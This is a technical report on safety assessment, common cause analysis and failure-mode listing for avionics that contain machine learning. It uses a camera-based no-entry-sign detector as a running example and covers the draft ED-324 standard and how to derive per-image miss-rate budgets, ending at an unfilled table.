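# Common cause analysis and fault injection for avionics that contain machine learning

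## Aircraft safety assessment and what a learned component changes

In an aircraft safety assessment, engineers identify how failures could harm the aircraft or the people in it, limit how often each harmful effect may occur, and show that the design stays within those limits. Modern aircraft meet these limits largely through safeguards, such as a second hydraulic system, a backup computer, or a monitor that shuts off a faulty output. Common cause analysis is the search for single events or errors that would defeat several safeguards at once when the designers had assumed those safeguards were independent. Fault injection means deliberately introducing a fault into a system, or into a simulation of it, to see what the fault does and whether anything catches it.

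Engineers developed both methods for equipment that people had designed in every detail. Aircraft makers now also want to use learned models. A learned model is a function, often a neural network, whose parameters come from training on data. In this report, training ends before the model enters service, and the parameters stay fixed after that. A learned component consists of one or more such models and their pre-processing, post-processing, software and hardware, all of which engineers assess as one unit.

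### From effects to safety objectives

Engineers start the assessment with the aircraft's functions, before considering which equipment performs them. In a functional hazard assessment, they work out what happens if the aircraft loses a function, such as braking, or if the function operates incorrectly. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft or its occupants that one or more failures can cause. Engineers classify each failure condition by its worst credible outcome. This classification determines the safety objective, which is the highest acceptable average probability of the failure condition, and the development assurance level (DAL), which is the rigour with which the maker must develop the function.

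| Severity | Typical effect | Safety objective per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload; passenger discomfort | 10⁻³ | D |
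| No safety effect | None | None | E |

These objectives are customary for large aeroplanes. US guidance for small aeroplanes allows higher probabilities in the more severe classes. According to Sofema Aviation Services (2023), a training company, the "catastrophic" class once covered any condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, whereas the current definition is based on deaths.

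A safety objective and a DAL address different problems. Pumps wear out, and records from many pumps yield a failure rate that an engineer can compare with a numerical objective. Software does not wear out, but if it contains an error, the same inputs will produce the same wrong result every time, and nobody can predict how often an undiscovered error will matter. As Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, the software standards therefore deliberately avoid failure probabilities. They rely instead on a disciplined process for finding and correcting errors, which is stricter at higher levels. Engineers assign numerical objectives only to hardware.

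The severity of a function's failure depends on how the aircraft uses the function. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a case study of a neural network that reads airport signs, assigns the function DAL D if it assists a pilot who is still looking out of the window. If its output feeds a system that steers the aircraft without a pilot, it needs DAL B or A, depending on the aircraft category. Schumann raises both cases for the same signs in *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*.

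### Fault trees and the assumption of independence

To find out whether a design meets a safety objective, engineers commonly draw a fault tree. It has the failure condition at the top and branches downwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it, until it reaches basic events with known probabilities. Where any one of several events is enough, an OR gate joins them and the engineer adds their probabilities (a good approximation when they are small). Where all of them must occur, an AND gate joins them. The general rule for two events is

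P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Only if A and B are independent may the engineer multiply P(A) by P(B) to get the probability that both occur, because P(B | A) then equals P(B).

Suppose an aircraft's wheel brakes can draw pressure from either of two hydraulic systems, and each system fails on one flight in 10,000 (the numbers in this example are invented). If the failures are independent, the probability of losing both systems is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ per flight. But if fragments from a burst tyre cut both hydraulic lines on one flight in a million, the probability of losing the brakes is about 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the calculated figure, and more reliable pumps would hardly reduce it.

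Common cause analysis looks for such events in three ways, and the brakes can illustrate all of them:

- Zonal safety analysis is the check of each physical area of the aircraft for hazards that arise from what is installed together. An engineer who inspects the wheel bay might find that both hydraulic lines run through it side by side, that fluid leaking from one would drip onto the valve of the other, or that a mechanic could connect the two lines the wrong way round.
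- Particular risks analysis is the study of specific events outside the system, such as fire, lightning, hail or a burst tyre, that can hit several items at once. The engineer takes one event, traces where the fragments would fly, and lists everything in their path.
- Common mode analysis is the check that failures which the fault tree combines as independent are independent in the real design. The two shut-off valves may come from one production batch with the same bad seal. They may take commands from two computers that run the same faulty software, or one mechanic may have filled both systems with the wrong fluid.

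Anyone who claims that failures are independent must show it. Sofema Aviation Services reproduces the regulatory definition of a single failure, which includes any set of occurrences "that cannot be shown to be independent from each other". Certification rules for large aeroplanes do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic failure condition, so two losses that might share a cause can make a design unacceptable even when the product of their calculated probabilities appears low enough. Independence also affects development assurance levels (DALs). For a catastrophic failure condition, a manufacturer may in some architectures develop two independent members to level B where a single member would need level A. The lower level is not justified if both members can contain the same error.

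The required depth of analysis depends on the severity of the failure condition. The main US guidance on the subject, the Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1B*, has separate provisions for minor, for major, and for hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions.

### Which standard governs what

Four documents guide this work, each with an American and a European designation. ARP4754B (ED-79B) governs the development of the aircraft and its systems, which covers requirements, architecture, integration, and the checks that these are right. ARP4761A (ED-135) governs safety assessment, including the hazard assessment, fault trees and all three parts of common cause analysis. DO-178C (ED-12C) governs software, and DO-254 (ED-80) governs electronic hardware such as programmable chips. The documents are not law, but regulators accept them as ways of showing compliance. SAE International's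 *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* acknowledges in its scope statement that other processes may be equally effective. How to interpret the documents is not always settled. In July 2026, SAE International issued *AIR1258 ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), a 42-page notice on parts of ARP4754B that may need explanation before people can put them into practice.

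DO-178C does not include common cause analysis. It does require robustness testing, which shows how software responds to abnormal inputs and conditions, such as out-of-range values, corrupted data from another system, an abnormal start-up, a calculation that overruns its time slot, or a change of state that the requirements forbid. Fault injection is one of several techniques for producing these conditions, and often a good one. No objective in DO-178C names it, although some vendors of test tools describe it as mandatory under the standard. A program can pass every robustness test even if one leaking pipe could disable both computers that run it, so robustness testing cannot replace common cause analysis.

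SAE International's *ARP4761 Guidelines and Methods for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process* (1996) has 331 pages. SAE's committee began revising it in 2004 and released the successor, *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), in December 2023 with 692 pages. According to Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure*, an article by a vendor of requirements tools, part of the growth comes from assessments of the whole aircraft, which practitioners had performed informally for years. The revision also added model-based safety analysis, in which engineers model how failures spread and a program derives the combinations, and it changed where teams document their DAL assignments. It kept the three common cause analyses. It still does not cover the safety of products already in service, which SAE addresses in ARP5150A and ARP5151A. This gap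 matters for a learned component because the scenes in front of a camera can change after approval while the model stays the same.

### The running example: a camera that looks for no-entry signs

The example used throughout is a system meant to warn a crew that is taxiing towards a part of the airport closed to them and marked by a no-entry sign, such as a taxiway for traffic in the other direction or a road that crosses the aircraft's path. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) contains the original safety assessment, which Pai adapted and partly corrected.

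Pre-processing converts the signal from a forward-facing video camera on the aircraft into images like those used to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of learned model suited to images. The network then classifies each image by whether it contains a no-entry sign. Post-processing collects 12 consecutive results and confirms a sign if enough of them, in any order, are detections. On confirmation, a conventional controller sends an alert to the flight warning system, which informs the crew. In the original design the controller can also apply the brakes, but Pai does not consider that function. Pre-processing, the network and post-processing together form the learned component.

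The figure of 12 follows from the time available. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and the system must detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. The pilot needs 3 seconds to react, and the brakes can slow the aircraft at up to 6 metres per second squared. At top taxi speed, the aircraft covers 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking. That leaves roughly 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to detect the sign, which is enough for 12 images at ten images a second.

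The hazard assessment contains two failure conditions, which are loss of the alert without the crew's knowledge and malfunction of the alert. Both are minor, with a safety objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour, because the pilot's lookout remains the primary barrier and the system only adds to it. Under the guidance, minor conditions do not normally require numerical proof, so the example is useful mainly as a low-stakes demonstration of the method.

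Pai's correction concerns the second of these conditions. A malfunction can be a false alert when there is no sign or a missing alert when there is one. The earlier fault tree equated a missing alert with loss of the alerting function. But an alert can also be missing when the camera, computers and warning system all work perfectly, because the network did not recognise the sign. Conventional analysis has no natural way to represent an event in which nothing has broken.

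The system also has a single channel, meaning one complete path from camera to alert, so the failure of any element disables the whole system. It has no second camera or network, so the engineers do not have to defend a claim that a second one is independent of the first. But the confirmation logic resembles redundancy, because the system can miss a sign in one image and still confirm it from others. Consecutive images of a sign in the same fog look much alike, and Pai acknowledges that the network's results on them are not independent.

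### Why existing software assurance fits badly

DO-178C requires traceability between requirements and code. Engineers refine system requirements into software requirements and write code to meet those, so a reviewer can trace any line of code to the requirement it serves. This is not possible with a neural network. Its code is short and generic, repeatedly multiplying, adding and comparing numbers. Its response to a no-entry sign depends on the values of its parameters, often millions of them, which are learned from data, and engineers cannot trace any single parameter to a requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer add in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that much of the intended behaviour is never written as a requirement, because it is implicit in the training images.

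Code coverage, the usual measure of test thoroughness, also fails for neural networks. Software teams record which parts of the code their tests have exercised, since untested code may hide an unintended function. But a network puts every image through essentially the same operations. A single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, but it reveals almost nothing about how the network will handle the next image. Moving the network from the training computers to the small processor on the aircraft can also subtly alter its results, because the software or arithmetic may differ.

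A learned model with fixed parameters is deterministic. Pai shows that identical images always give identical outputs, right or wrong. It is therefore misleading to call such a model unpredictable, as engineers in the field often do, or to attribute "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to it, the phrase used on *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, the page of the EUROCAE committee drafting the new standard. The randomness comes from which images the aircraft encounters. If the network misses the sign in a fixed set of images that makes up 2% of those it meets in service, its probability of failure per image is 2%. Pai therefore includes insufficient performance of the learned component in the fault tree as a basic event with a probability, and calls this a departure from conventional practice, which would leave out software errors.

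The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), take a different view. They describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, and count only the supporting hardware as subject to random failure. They also equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and accepted error. These statements are hard to reconcile. If a model may miss some signs and still qualify, the calculation needs to include its misses, as Pai's treatment does. But the resulting probability is only as good as the knowledge of which images will occur and how often. That knowledge belongs to the operational design domain, which states the conditions in which the learned component must work, with their ranges and expected frequencies.

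Common cause analysis needs more than a new entry in the fault tree when a system contains machine learning. Conventional computers with separate power, wiring and programs have few ways left to fail together, but two neural networks with the same separation can still miss the same sign because they trained on similar images.

### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, formed a joint committee in 2019 to address these gaps. The committee listed them in SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) and published a taxonomy in December 2024. Its main task is to write a standard, designated both ED-324 and ARP6983, for developing and assuring systems that contain machine learning.

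Under the draft, ARP4754B still governs the system, and DO-178C and DO-254 still govern software and hardware. Between these levels, the draft adds objectives for the learned component, which it calls a "machine learning constituent". They cover data, training, verification, and the transfer of the trained model to the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that engineers must check the faithfulness of this transfer after integration, because they cannot check it on separate software or hardware items. Conventional safety assessment stays largely the same, with additional considerations for learned components.

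According to slides from SAE International and EUROCAE, Issue 1 will cover only supervised learning, in which the training examples are labelled with the correct answers, and non-adaptive models, which do not change in service. It will not apply above DAL C, so a maker may not use the standard at all if the hazard assessment leads to a higher level. Information security and human factors are outside its scope, though separate subgroups have begun work on both. The sign detector would fall within these limits as a pilot's aid at DAL D, but not if it steered the aircraft.

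ED-324 was still a draft in early October 2026, so it was not yet an established means of compliance. Two target dates are in circulation because the schedule changed. In August 2025 the committee aimed for June 2026. At that point a first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) had just opened, and a second ballot was planned for March 2026. In June 2026, EUROCAE's annual report (2026) still listed ED-324 among the standards under development. EUROCAE's page for the committee now gives a target of 31 December 2026 for the standard and June 2027 for the accompanying collection of use cases.

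The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worried chiefly that the draft might not be ready in time for its own rulemaking. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA objected that the draft concentrates on the development process and gives too little attention to the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to define requirements for properties such as expected error, sensitivity to small input changes, and data completeness, and to show that the deployed system meets them.

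### Rules in Europe and approvals in the United States

EASA published its first proposal for binding material, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. A notice of proposed amendment is a draft for public comment and is not itself binding. EASA describes this notice as detailed specifications for trustworthy artificial intelligence in aviation, written in response to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act. It covers assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general specifications to individual fields of aviation.

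Until these rules and the standard arrive, manufacturers must agree with the authority on the evidence for each project. EASA does this through special conditions based on its concept papers, and for now accepts only offline supervised learning in components that contain no DAL A or B items. In the United States, the FAA uses issue papers, each of which records how one applicant will show compliance on a novel point. Collins Aerospace obtained one for a small neural network that recommends cruising levels to pilots. The company chose this advisory function because its criticality was low (DAL D), and the FAA still required the network to meet the full assurance requirements for that level.

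## Listing the ways a learned component can fail

A failure mode is a way in which an item fails to do its job, such as a valve that sticks open. Engineers list the failure modes before they calculate or test anything, because fault trees and fault injection can cover only the events and faults that someone has thought to include. For a learned component, it helps to list the ways the output can be wrong separately from the causes. An output can be wrong in only a few ways, so an engineer can list them all without understanding how the network works inside. There are more causes, and several have no counterpart in conventional equipment.

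### Wrong outputs

The output of a sign detector can be wrong in six ways:

- No output. The camera, processor or power supply has stopped, and the controller receives nothing.
- Late output. The results are correct but arrive too late to be useful. If an overloaded processor handles five images a second instead of ten, collecting 12 results takes 2.4 seconds, and at top taxi speed the aircraft covers 37 metres in that time. It then has 48 metres left, while the pilot's reaction and the braking need 66.
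- Missed sign. A no-entry sign is in view and the component does not confirm it.
- False sign. The component confirms a sign that is not there, and the crew brakes for nothing or learns to ignore the alert. Pai derives requirements for missed signs only, and acknowledges that they are too optimistic until they also cover false detections.
- Wrong class. The network in the example has only two classes, so mistaking another sign for a no-entry sign counts as a false sign. A network with more classes needs a separate entry, and some confusions matter more than others. Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues, in *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, point out that an aircraft on approach must not mistake a motorway for a runway, whereas confusing a car with a fire engine on the runway hardly matters as long as the system detects an obstacle.
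- Wrong position. The network finds the sign but draws the box around it in the wrong place, which Pai counts as a miss. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, the boxes from two networks overlapped by 0.66 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. The system accepted any overlap above 0.32, which two boxes of equal size still reach when one sits half a width to the side of the other. That could matter if the system has to tell a sign on its own taxiway from one on the next.

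The severity of a wrong output also depends on when it occurs, so each entry should state the phase of operation. In *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies*, Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén assess an imaginary landing aid whose neural networks look for runway lights, surfaces and markings in haze. If the aid has found nothing by the height at which the pilot must decide whether to continue, the pilot breaks off the approach, and the effect is minor. Losing an object below that height is major, and losing it in the last 100 feet is hazardous. Matching an object to the wrong place on the aid's airport map is catastrophic, because the pilot cannot notice the error and will follow the guidance. The safety objectives for these four failures differ by up to a factor of a million, although the same network could cause all of them.

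### Causes shared with conventional equipment

Hardware faults, coding errors and timing overruns affect a learned component as they affect any computer. A practical way to find them is to take the assumptions of an existing analysis and ask what happens if each is false. Pai assumes that the camera works, is calibrated and is firmly mounted, that images arrive intact and in order, and that pre-processing adds nothing harmful. The corresponding failure modes are a dead camera, a miscalibrated lens, a loose mount, a scrambled or frozen video stream, and faulty pre-processing.

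Some of these familiar faults are harder to notice when a network receives their results, because a network returns an answer for any array of numbers of the right size, even if the numbers are meaningless. If a coding error in pre-processing swaps the red and blue channels, the red no-entry sign reaches the network as a blue one. The program does not crash and every image arrives on time, but the network may stop detecting signs. If the video stream freezes on one frame, post-processing receives 12 identical results and treats them as 12 separate observations.

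The stored parameters can also be wrong even if training went well, for instance if a mechanic loaded an old version or a particle flipped a bit. DO-178C has a category for data files that influence a program's behaviour, but using it requires verifying all the behaviour that results from the file. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) consider this impossible for large learned models, so they do not use the category. A checksum can confirm that the file on the aircraft matches the approved file, but not that the approved parameters give the right answers.

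### Why a frozen model repeats its errors

Restarting a computer can clear a flipped bit from its working memory, and a spare can replace a dead processor, but neither corrects an error that the model learned in training. A frozen model gives the same answer to the same image, and the network in the sign detector has no memory, as Pai notes, so earlier images cannot change its result. A restart reloads the same parameters, and an identical copy on a second computer contains them too. If the model misses a sign in an image that both computers receive, their outputs agree and comparing them does not reveal the error. Even two differently trained models can be wrong on the same image.

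*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) describes learning algorithms as fundamentally stochastic. This is true of training, which commonly starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two runs produce two different functions. Once the parameters are fixed, this randomness is gone. Outputs can still vary slightly if a parallel processor adds numbers in a varying order and rounds them differently. The software on the aircraft has to prevent this if its results are to be exactly repeatable.

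A moving camera almost never captures the same image twice, so the network may miss a sign in one image and detect it in the next. This is why combining 12 results can help. In the worst case that Pai describes, the network misses the sign in all 12 similar images, and the post-processing, working as designed, rejects the sign.

A repeatable component could be tested completely if it had few enough possible inputs. Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues give the example of a 512 by 512 pixel image in which each pixel can have 2²⁴ colours. There are about 2 to the power of 6.3 million such images, so tests can only sample them.

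### Causes specific to learning

Delseny and colleagues distinguish three sources of error in learning. The chosen type of model may be unable to represent the right function (approximation error), the training examples are only a sample of the possible inputs (estimation error), and the training algorithm may stop before it finds the best parameters (optimisation error). These categories are hard to use in a failure mode list because measuring each error would require knowing the ideal function. Engineers can look for signs of the causes below in the data, the model or the test results.

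**Gaps in the data.** Training adjusts the parameters to reduce errors on the examples supplied, but it doesn't control what the model does with inputs unlike any of them. *Runway Sign Classifier* specifies images from three American airports, in four kinds of weather, at dawn, morning, afternoon and dusk, taken 10 to 16 metres from the sign. Its second network reached an average precision of 100% on its test images. The system in the emergency braking example, however, has to find the sign between 85 and 66 metres away, where it looks four to eight times smaller. The dataset would contain no images from that distance, and none taken at night. The short range may suit the classifier's own purpose, but the perfect score would not show how well the network could do the braking system's task. Engineers can find such gaps before training by comparing the dataset with the operational design domain,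 condition by condition.

**Label errors.** If annotators make the same mistake in the training and test images, the network learns the mistake and the test scores it as correct. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a runway detector with a target of at most one failure in 10,000 approaches. Outside companies labelled its images in batches, and the developers checked a random sample from each batch. Finding no errors in a sample of 300 labels shows, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 1% of the labels are wrong. Showing that fewer than one in 10,000 are wrong would take a sample of about 30,000 labels with no errors. The label error rate and the failure rate are not directly comparable, since one bad label does not cause one failed approach, and scattered errors partly cancel out in training. Consistent errors, such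 as skipping every sign that is half covered by snow, are more dangerous.

**Reliance on an accidental feature.** A network can give the right answers in training by using something that happens to accompany the sign. If every no-entry sign in the training images stands on grass, the network may rely partly on the grass and miss a sign on concrete. Simulated images carry a similar risk because a simulator draws all its signs in much the same way. Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues cite experiments in which networks trained only on synthetic images were less accurate on real images than networks trained on real ones. In those experiments, training on synthetic images first and real ones afterwards gave the best results. Reliance on drawing artefacts would explain the lower accuracy, but so would a general lack of realism in the synthetic images.

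The runway detector's developers deliberately accept a related dependence. According to *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, they make sure the training images include every runway the aircraft will use. This should improve detection on those runways, but the network might learn to recognise their surroundings instead of runways in general, and good results on the same runways would not show which it had learned. A more informative test changes the background while keeping the runway or sign, and then does the reverse.

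**Errors clustered in one region of the inputs.** A model's errors are rarely spread evenly over its inputs, and a whole approach to a sign can fall within a region where the model does badly. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) studied an Airbus prototype that sorts small grey images into aircraft, vehicles, people and empty scenes. The prototype classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly. A verification program then searched for changes in contrast, up or down, that would alter these correct answers. It found one for 42 images when changes were limited to 10%, and for 306 when the limit was 50%. Fog lowers the contrast of every image in a sequence, so errors of this kind would tend to occur together. Because the search also included increases in contrast, the figure of 306 does not predict how many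 images fog would affect.

**Large output changes from small input changes.** The same study let each pixel change independently by a small amount. With changes of up to 5% of the brightness scale, the program found a pattern that altered the answer for 325 of 1,097 images. It proved that no such pattern existed for 235 and could not settle the rest in the time allowed. At 10%, it found a pattern for 829 images and ruled one out for 14. Making the whole image lighter or darker by up to 50% of the scale altered the answer for only 139 images.

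The reason is easiest to see in a single weighted sum of pixel values. If each pixel changes by at most ε, the sum can change by as much as

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

where the w's are the weights. This maximum occurs when every small change pushes the sum in the same direction. Random changes mostly cancel out. For the 1,024 pixels of the prototype's images and weights of equal size, the worst pattern has about 32 times the effect of typical random noise. The figures from Elboher and colleagues therefore show that harmful patterns exist, but not how often a real camera would produce one. Airbus does not intend to use this network in a product and is developing more robust ones.

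**High confidence in a wrong answer.** Many networks end with a formula called softmax, which converts the score yᵢ of each class into a number between 0 and 1:

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / (exp(y₁) + … + exp(yₖ)).

The k results always add up to 1, so they look like probabilities. If a foggy image scores 7 for "no sign" and 1 for "sign", softmax gives 99.8% for "no sign". The formula has no outcome for an image unlike anything in training, so, as Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues explain, a network can report high confidence where its training gave it no basis for an answer. They cite a comparison in which every alternative measure of uncertainty did better than softmax. The more cautious measures rejected more of the wrong answers but also more of the correct ones. A confidence threshold, such as the 95% used in *Runway Sign Classifier*, removes a false detection only if its confidence is low, and it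 cannot recover a sign that the network has missed with high confidence.

**Changes from compression or conversion.** Training usually uses 32-bit numbers with a floating decimal point, but the processor on the aircraft may work faster with 8-bit whole numbers, or may support nothing else. Converting the model to such numbers is called quantization. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the usual method. It divides the range from α to β into equal steps of size

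s = (β − α) / (2ⁿ − 1),

where n is the number of bits, and rounds each value to the nearest step. With 8 bits and a range from −1 to 1, a step is 0.008 and the rounding error at most 0.004. But if a single parameter has the value 20 and the range has to stretch from −20 to 20, a step is 0.157, and every parameter smaller than 0.078 becomes zero.

The intermediate results inside the network need ranges too. In static quantization, engineers fix these ranges in advance by running a set of representative images through the network. If the set contains no images with low sun, the ranges may not suit such images, and the converted model may fail on some that the original handled correctly. Cima and colleagues warn that quantization after training changes the model fundamentally and can invalidate properties that engineers had verified on the original. Pruning, which removes the parts of a network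 that contribute least, has a similar risk, because a part that contributes little on average may matter in a rare condition. The processor can also change the results. Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén note that some AI accelerators are designed to calculate inexactly to save power. Engineers can detect all these changes by running the same test images through the original model and the model on the aircraft's processor, then comparing the results one by one. Comparing only overall accuracy could hide the changes, since new errors may offset corrected ones.

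**The environment can change while the model stays fixed.** After approval, the airport can change, or the aircraft can move to a different route. Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén mention that infrared cameras may not see LED lamps, which give off little heat. A detector trained on infrared images of older lamps could therefore stop finding the runway lights when an airport replaces them with LEDs, although nothing on the aircraft has changed. The landing aid's airport map would receive an update about every 28 days, but its networks would not.

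The average failure probability can rise when the mix of scenes changes, even if every scene is familiar. Suppose a model misses 1% of signs in clear weather and 30% in fog (invented figures). If 5% of its encounters with signs occur in fog, it misses 2.5% overall. If the airline moves the aircraft to a foggier airport and that share rises to 20%, it misses 6.8%. Pai therefore ties the failure probability to a period over which the mix of inputs can be expected to stay stable.

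### Why "low accuracy" is not a failure mode

A single entry for "low accuracy", with the test score as its probability, is not enough to cover all the learning-specific causes, because it combines errors with different consequences. The Airbus prototype, for example, had an accuracy of 85.3%, which means 197 wrong answers. It is impossible to tell from the score how many of these were people classified as empty scenes, which could lead to a collision, and how many were aircraft classified as vehicles, which might not matter. An analyst who has only the score cannot assign a severity to the entry or place it under the right event in the fault tree.

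Accuracy also depends on how common the signs are. If one image in 1,000 contains a no-entry sign, a network that never reports one is 99.9% accurate and misses every sign.

How often the component fails depends on the pattern of the network's misses as well as their rate, so even a correct miss rate is not enough. Suppose a network misses 10% of the images containing a sign, and post-processing needs at least six detections in 12 images to confirm a sign. If the misses are independent, the component fails to confirm about one sign in 20,000. If the network instead misses every image of one sign in ten and no images of the others, the component fails to confirm one sign in ten.

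A usable entry names the wrong output, the condition in which it occurs and the suspected cause, for example "misses a no-entry sign at more than 60 metres in fog, because the training data contain no such images". An engineer can estimate how often that condition occurs, test the detector in it, and decide whether to collect more data or prohibit use in fog. The table lists the sign detector's failure modes in this form, grouped by cause.

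| Failure mode | Effect at the output | Warning in operation | Analysis or test that can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, processor or power failure | No output | Yes, if the controller checks for missing results | Fault tree; fault injection |
| Timing overrun | Late output | Yes, if a timer checks each result | Timing analysis; tests at full processor load |
| Frozen or corrupted video | Missed or false sign | Only with frame counters or checksums | Fault injection on the video link |
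| Coding error before or after the network | Any wrong output | Usually none | Code review; requirements-based tests; comparison with the pre-processing used in training |
| Wrong or corrupted parameters | Any wrong output, or no visible effect | Only with version and memory checks | Configuration audit; hardware fault injection |
| Gap in the training data | Missed or false sign in the missing condition | None, unless a monitor recognises unfamiliar images | Comparison of the data with the operational design domain; tests in each condition |
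| Label errors | Missed or false sign, or wrong position | None | Independent relabelling of a sample; review of the labelling instructions |
| Reliance on an accidental feature | Missed sign in a new setting; false sign where the feature appears alone | None | Tests that change the sign and background separately |
| Errors clustered in one region | Sign missed throughout an approach | None | Test results broken down by condition; tests on complete image sequences |
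| High confidence in a wrong answer | Missed or false sign with a high score | None; the high score hides the error | Comparison of scores with actual correctness, including on unfamiliar images |
| Sensitivity to small changes | Result changes between similar images | Sometimes, if successive results disagree | Formal verification; tests with added noise |
| Compression or conversion | Any wrong output that the original model did not give | None | Image-by-image comparison of the original and converted models |
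| Drift of the operating environment | Gradual or sudden rise in missed or false signs | None on a single flight | In-service records; regular review of the operational design domain |

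## Setting a failure budget for the learned component

An event such as "misses a no-entry sign in fog" needs a probability before it can go into a fault tree, and the probabilities in the tree must add up to no more than the safety objective for the failure condition at the top. Engineers therefore give each element of a system a share of that objective, called its failure budget. This is routine for pumps and processors, but engineers disagree about whether such a number is meaningful for learned models.

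### Can a repeatable error have a probability?

According to the August 2025 slides by SAE International and EUROCAE, a deployed model is either correct or incorrect, like conventional software, and has no failure rate. The slides do allow a qualified model to have open problem reports, which are records of known errors the developer has not corrected.

Two years earlier, Pai (2023) had put the question to a mailing list of safety engineers in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, and said opinion was split, as it is over conventional software. He also thought EASA contradicted itself by accepting failure rates for learned models in its concept paper while holding that software has none.

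In his 2025 paper, Pai defines the failure probability of a model as the frequency of the inputs on which it errs:

P(failure) = sum over all inputs x of e(x) × P(x).

Here P(x) is the probability that input x occurs in service, and e(x) is 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. In a frozen model e(x) is fixed, so the only randomness is in which inputs occur.

This definition applies equally to an ordinary program with a bug. Pai still has a practical reason to include the model's errors in his fault tree and leave out those of the conventional alerting logic. Developers can correct the bugs they find in ordinary code, but they cannot measure how often the remaining bugs will matter. Developers of a learned model know in advance that it will miss some signs. They accept a certain rate of misses and can estimate it from test images if they know how often each kind of image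 occurs.

The opponents still have a point, because a number in a fault tree can look better supported than it is. An assessor should ask for the evidence behind the input distribution P(x), as well as the test results, before accepting a failure probability for a model.

Some developers combine a probability with a development assurance level (DAL). In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, the runway detector has both a DAL of C and a limit of one failure in 10,000 approaches. The test images have to represent the whole operational design domain, with rare cases weighted by how often they should occur. The same paper reports that EASA considers such an estimate of failure probability necessary but not sufficient. According to *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, EASA expects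 applicants under the second issue of its concept paper to estimate a failure probability from performance metrics and add a margin for unfamiliar data. EASA (2026) released a third issue for comment until 12 August. European applicants should therefore expect to supply a probability alongside their development evidence, even if ED-324 keeps to the view in the slides.

### From the safety objective to a miss rate per image

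The sign detector's objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour amounts to 4 × 10⁻³ over an average flight of four hours. Dmitriev and colleagues allotted a tenth of this, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, to signs that the system fails to confirm. They assumed that an aircraft meets two no-entry signs per flight, so they halved the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai uses the same budget but states it per taxi operation, which is also the budget per sign if the aircraft meets one sign on the way to the runway and one on the way back. If the aircraft met six signs per flight instead of two, the same 4 × 10⁻⁴ would allow only 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ for each.

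Other events draw on the same objective, including random hardware failures in the controller, the warning system and the processor that runs the network.

The next step translates the budget into a requirement on the network. In Pai's design, post-processing confirms a sign if at least 6 of 12 images contain a detection, so it fails to confirm the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more. Suppose the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images. The probability of exactly m misses then follows the binomial distribution:

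P(m misses) = C(12, m) × pᵐ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ.

C(12, m) is the number of ways to choose which m of the 12 images are misses. For p = 0.1, each pattern of 7 misses and 5 detections has a probability of 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 5.9 × 10⁻⁸. There are 792 such patterns, which together contribute 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Eight misses add 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, nine add 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, and the remaining terms are negligible. The total is about 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget.

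A miss rate of 0.124 would use up the whole budget. Pai therefore requires a rate of at most 0.1 in testing and sets 0.124 as the limit for the generalisation error, which is the expected error rate over all the images the network could meet in service. The difference leaves a margin in case testing underestimates the error rate.

The permissible miss rate depends on how many detections the post-processing demands. Pai reads a range of about 0.087 to 0.177 from a graph for thresholds between seven and five detections. Solving the formula directly gives slightly lower limits:

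| Detections needed to confirm a sign | Misses that prevent confirmation | Highest miss rate per image within the budget |
|---|---|---|
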